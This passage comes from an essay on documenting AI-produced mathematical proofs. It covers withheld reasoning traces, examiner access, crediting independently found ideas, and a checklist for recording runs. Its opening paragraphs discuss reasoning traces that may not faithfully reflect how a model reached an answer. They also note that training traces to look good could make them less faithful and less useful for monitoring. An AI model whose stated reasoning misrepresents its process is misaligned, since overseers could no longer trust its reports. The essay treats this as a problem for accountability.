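If d is 0.25, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with planted hints, and k is 0.2, which is an invented value, the limit is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Such a summary would raise the probability that the model worked the answer out itself from 50% to only about 51%. Ten summaries are also a small sample of 372 groups, and they would be more informative if outsiders had picked them.

Companies have reasons for withholding raw traces. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience, its competitive advantage and the value of traces for monitoring. It wanted to monitor traces that it had not trained to follow its content rules, but it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. The competitive worry is real because a rival can train on published traces, much as the Qwen2.5 models in the truncation experiments learned from DeepSeek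 R1's. Publication could also tempt a developer to train its traces to look good, which would make them less faithful.

These are good reasons not to publish every trace, but much weaker reasons not to keep the traces or show them to an examiner who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has already shared 29 raw, unsummarized traces from its o3-mini-high model for Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, and fourteen mathematicians analysed them. They were studying how the model reasons, but an examiner could read traces for signs of recall under the same kind of arrangement.

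OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it announced three results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the results. The shepherds also advised the company on how to release each result, which gave researchers more influence over publication. But a manuscript is the end product of the model's work, and it is unclear whether the shepherds or anyone else received more of the process record.

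### Credit for an idea found twice

Independent creation defeats a copyright claim, but mathematicians who arrive at an idea independently must still cite earlier work on it, as Steven Miller's complaint about the sphere-packing proof illustrates. AGMAI asks AI companies to follow the same custom by searching the literature for related ideas and citing the original papers, even if the model found the ideas independently.

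A bibliography that follows this rule is poor evidence of what the model used, because it may include papers that someone found in a later search and the model never encountered. Developers can prevent confusion by keeping two lists, one of the sources the model opened or named during the run and one of related work that people or other models found later. The published paper should cite relevant work from both.

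Mathematicians are also reconsidering how much credit should go to whoever proves a result first. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends valuing the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with theirs. It also predicts that mathematics will move away from mainly valuing the first demonstration of a result. Disputes like Buckmaster's would then matter less. But a mathematician who asks for credit for an independent proof may have to show that it was independent, and dated drafts would also help with that.

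### A checklist

Before the run:

- List every problem the model will attempt, and note how you chose each one.
- Record the exact checkpoint, the newest date in each stage of its training data, and whether the data includes users' conversations.
- Note whether training ever rewarded or penalized reasoning traces.
- Save the prompts, hidden instructions and attached files.
- Publish a dated hash of all this.

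During the run:

- Save the raw traces and the messages between agents.
- Log every search and tool call, with the text that came back.
- Save each follow-up prompt, with its author and the reason for it.
- Keep failed and abandoned attempts.
- Send copies to an outside custodian as the run proceeds.

After the run:

- Save the first complete output before anyone edits it.
- Publish a dated hash of the full record.
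- Search the literature in several languages, and record the date, databases and search terms.
- Keep the sources the model used separate from related work found later.
- Keep the checkpoint and a searchable copy of the training data.

On publication:

- Release the prompts, time, cost and number of problems tried, including the failures.
- Label summaries as summaries, and say who or what wrote them.
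- Cite earlier work that contains the same ideas, even if the model found them independently.
- Record every later correction, with its date and source.
- Name the custodian, and explain how someone with a complaint can request an examination.
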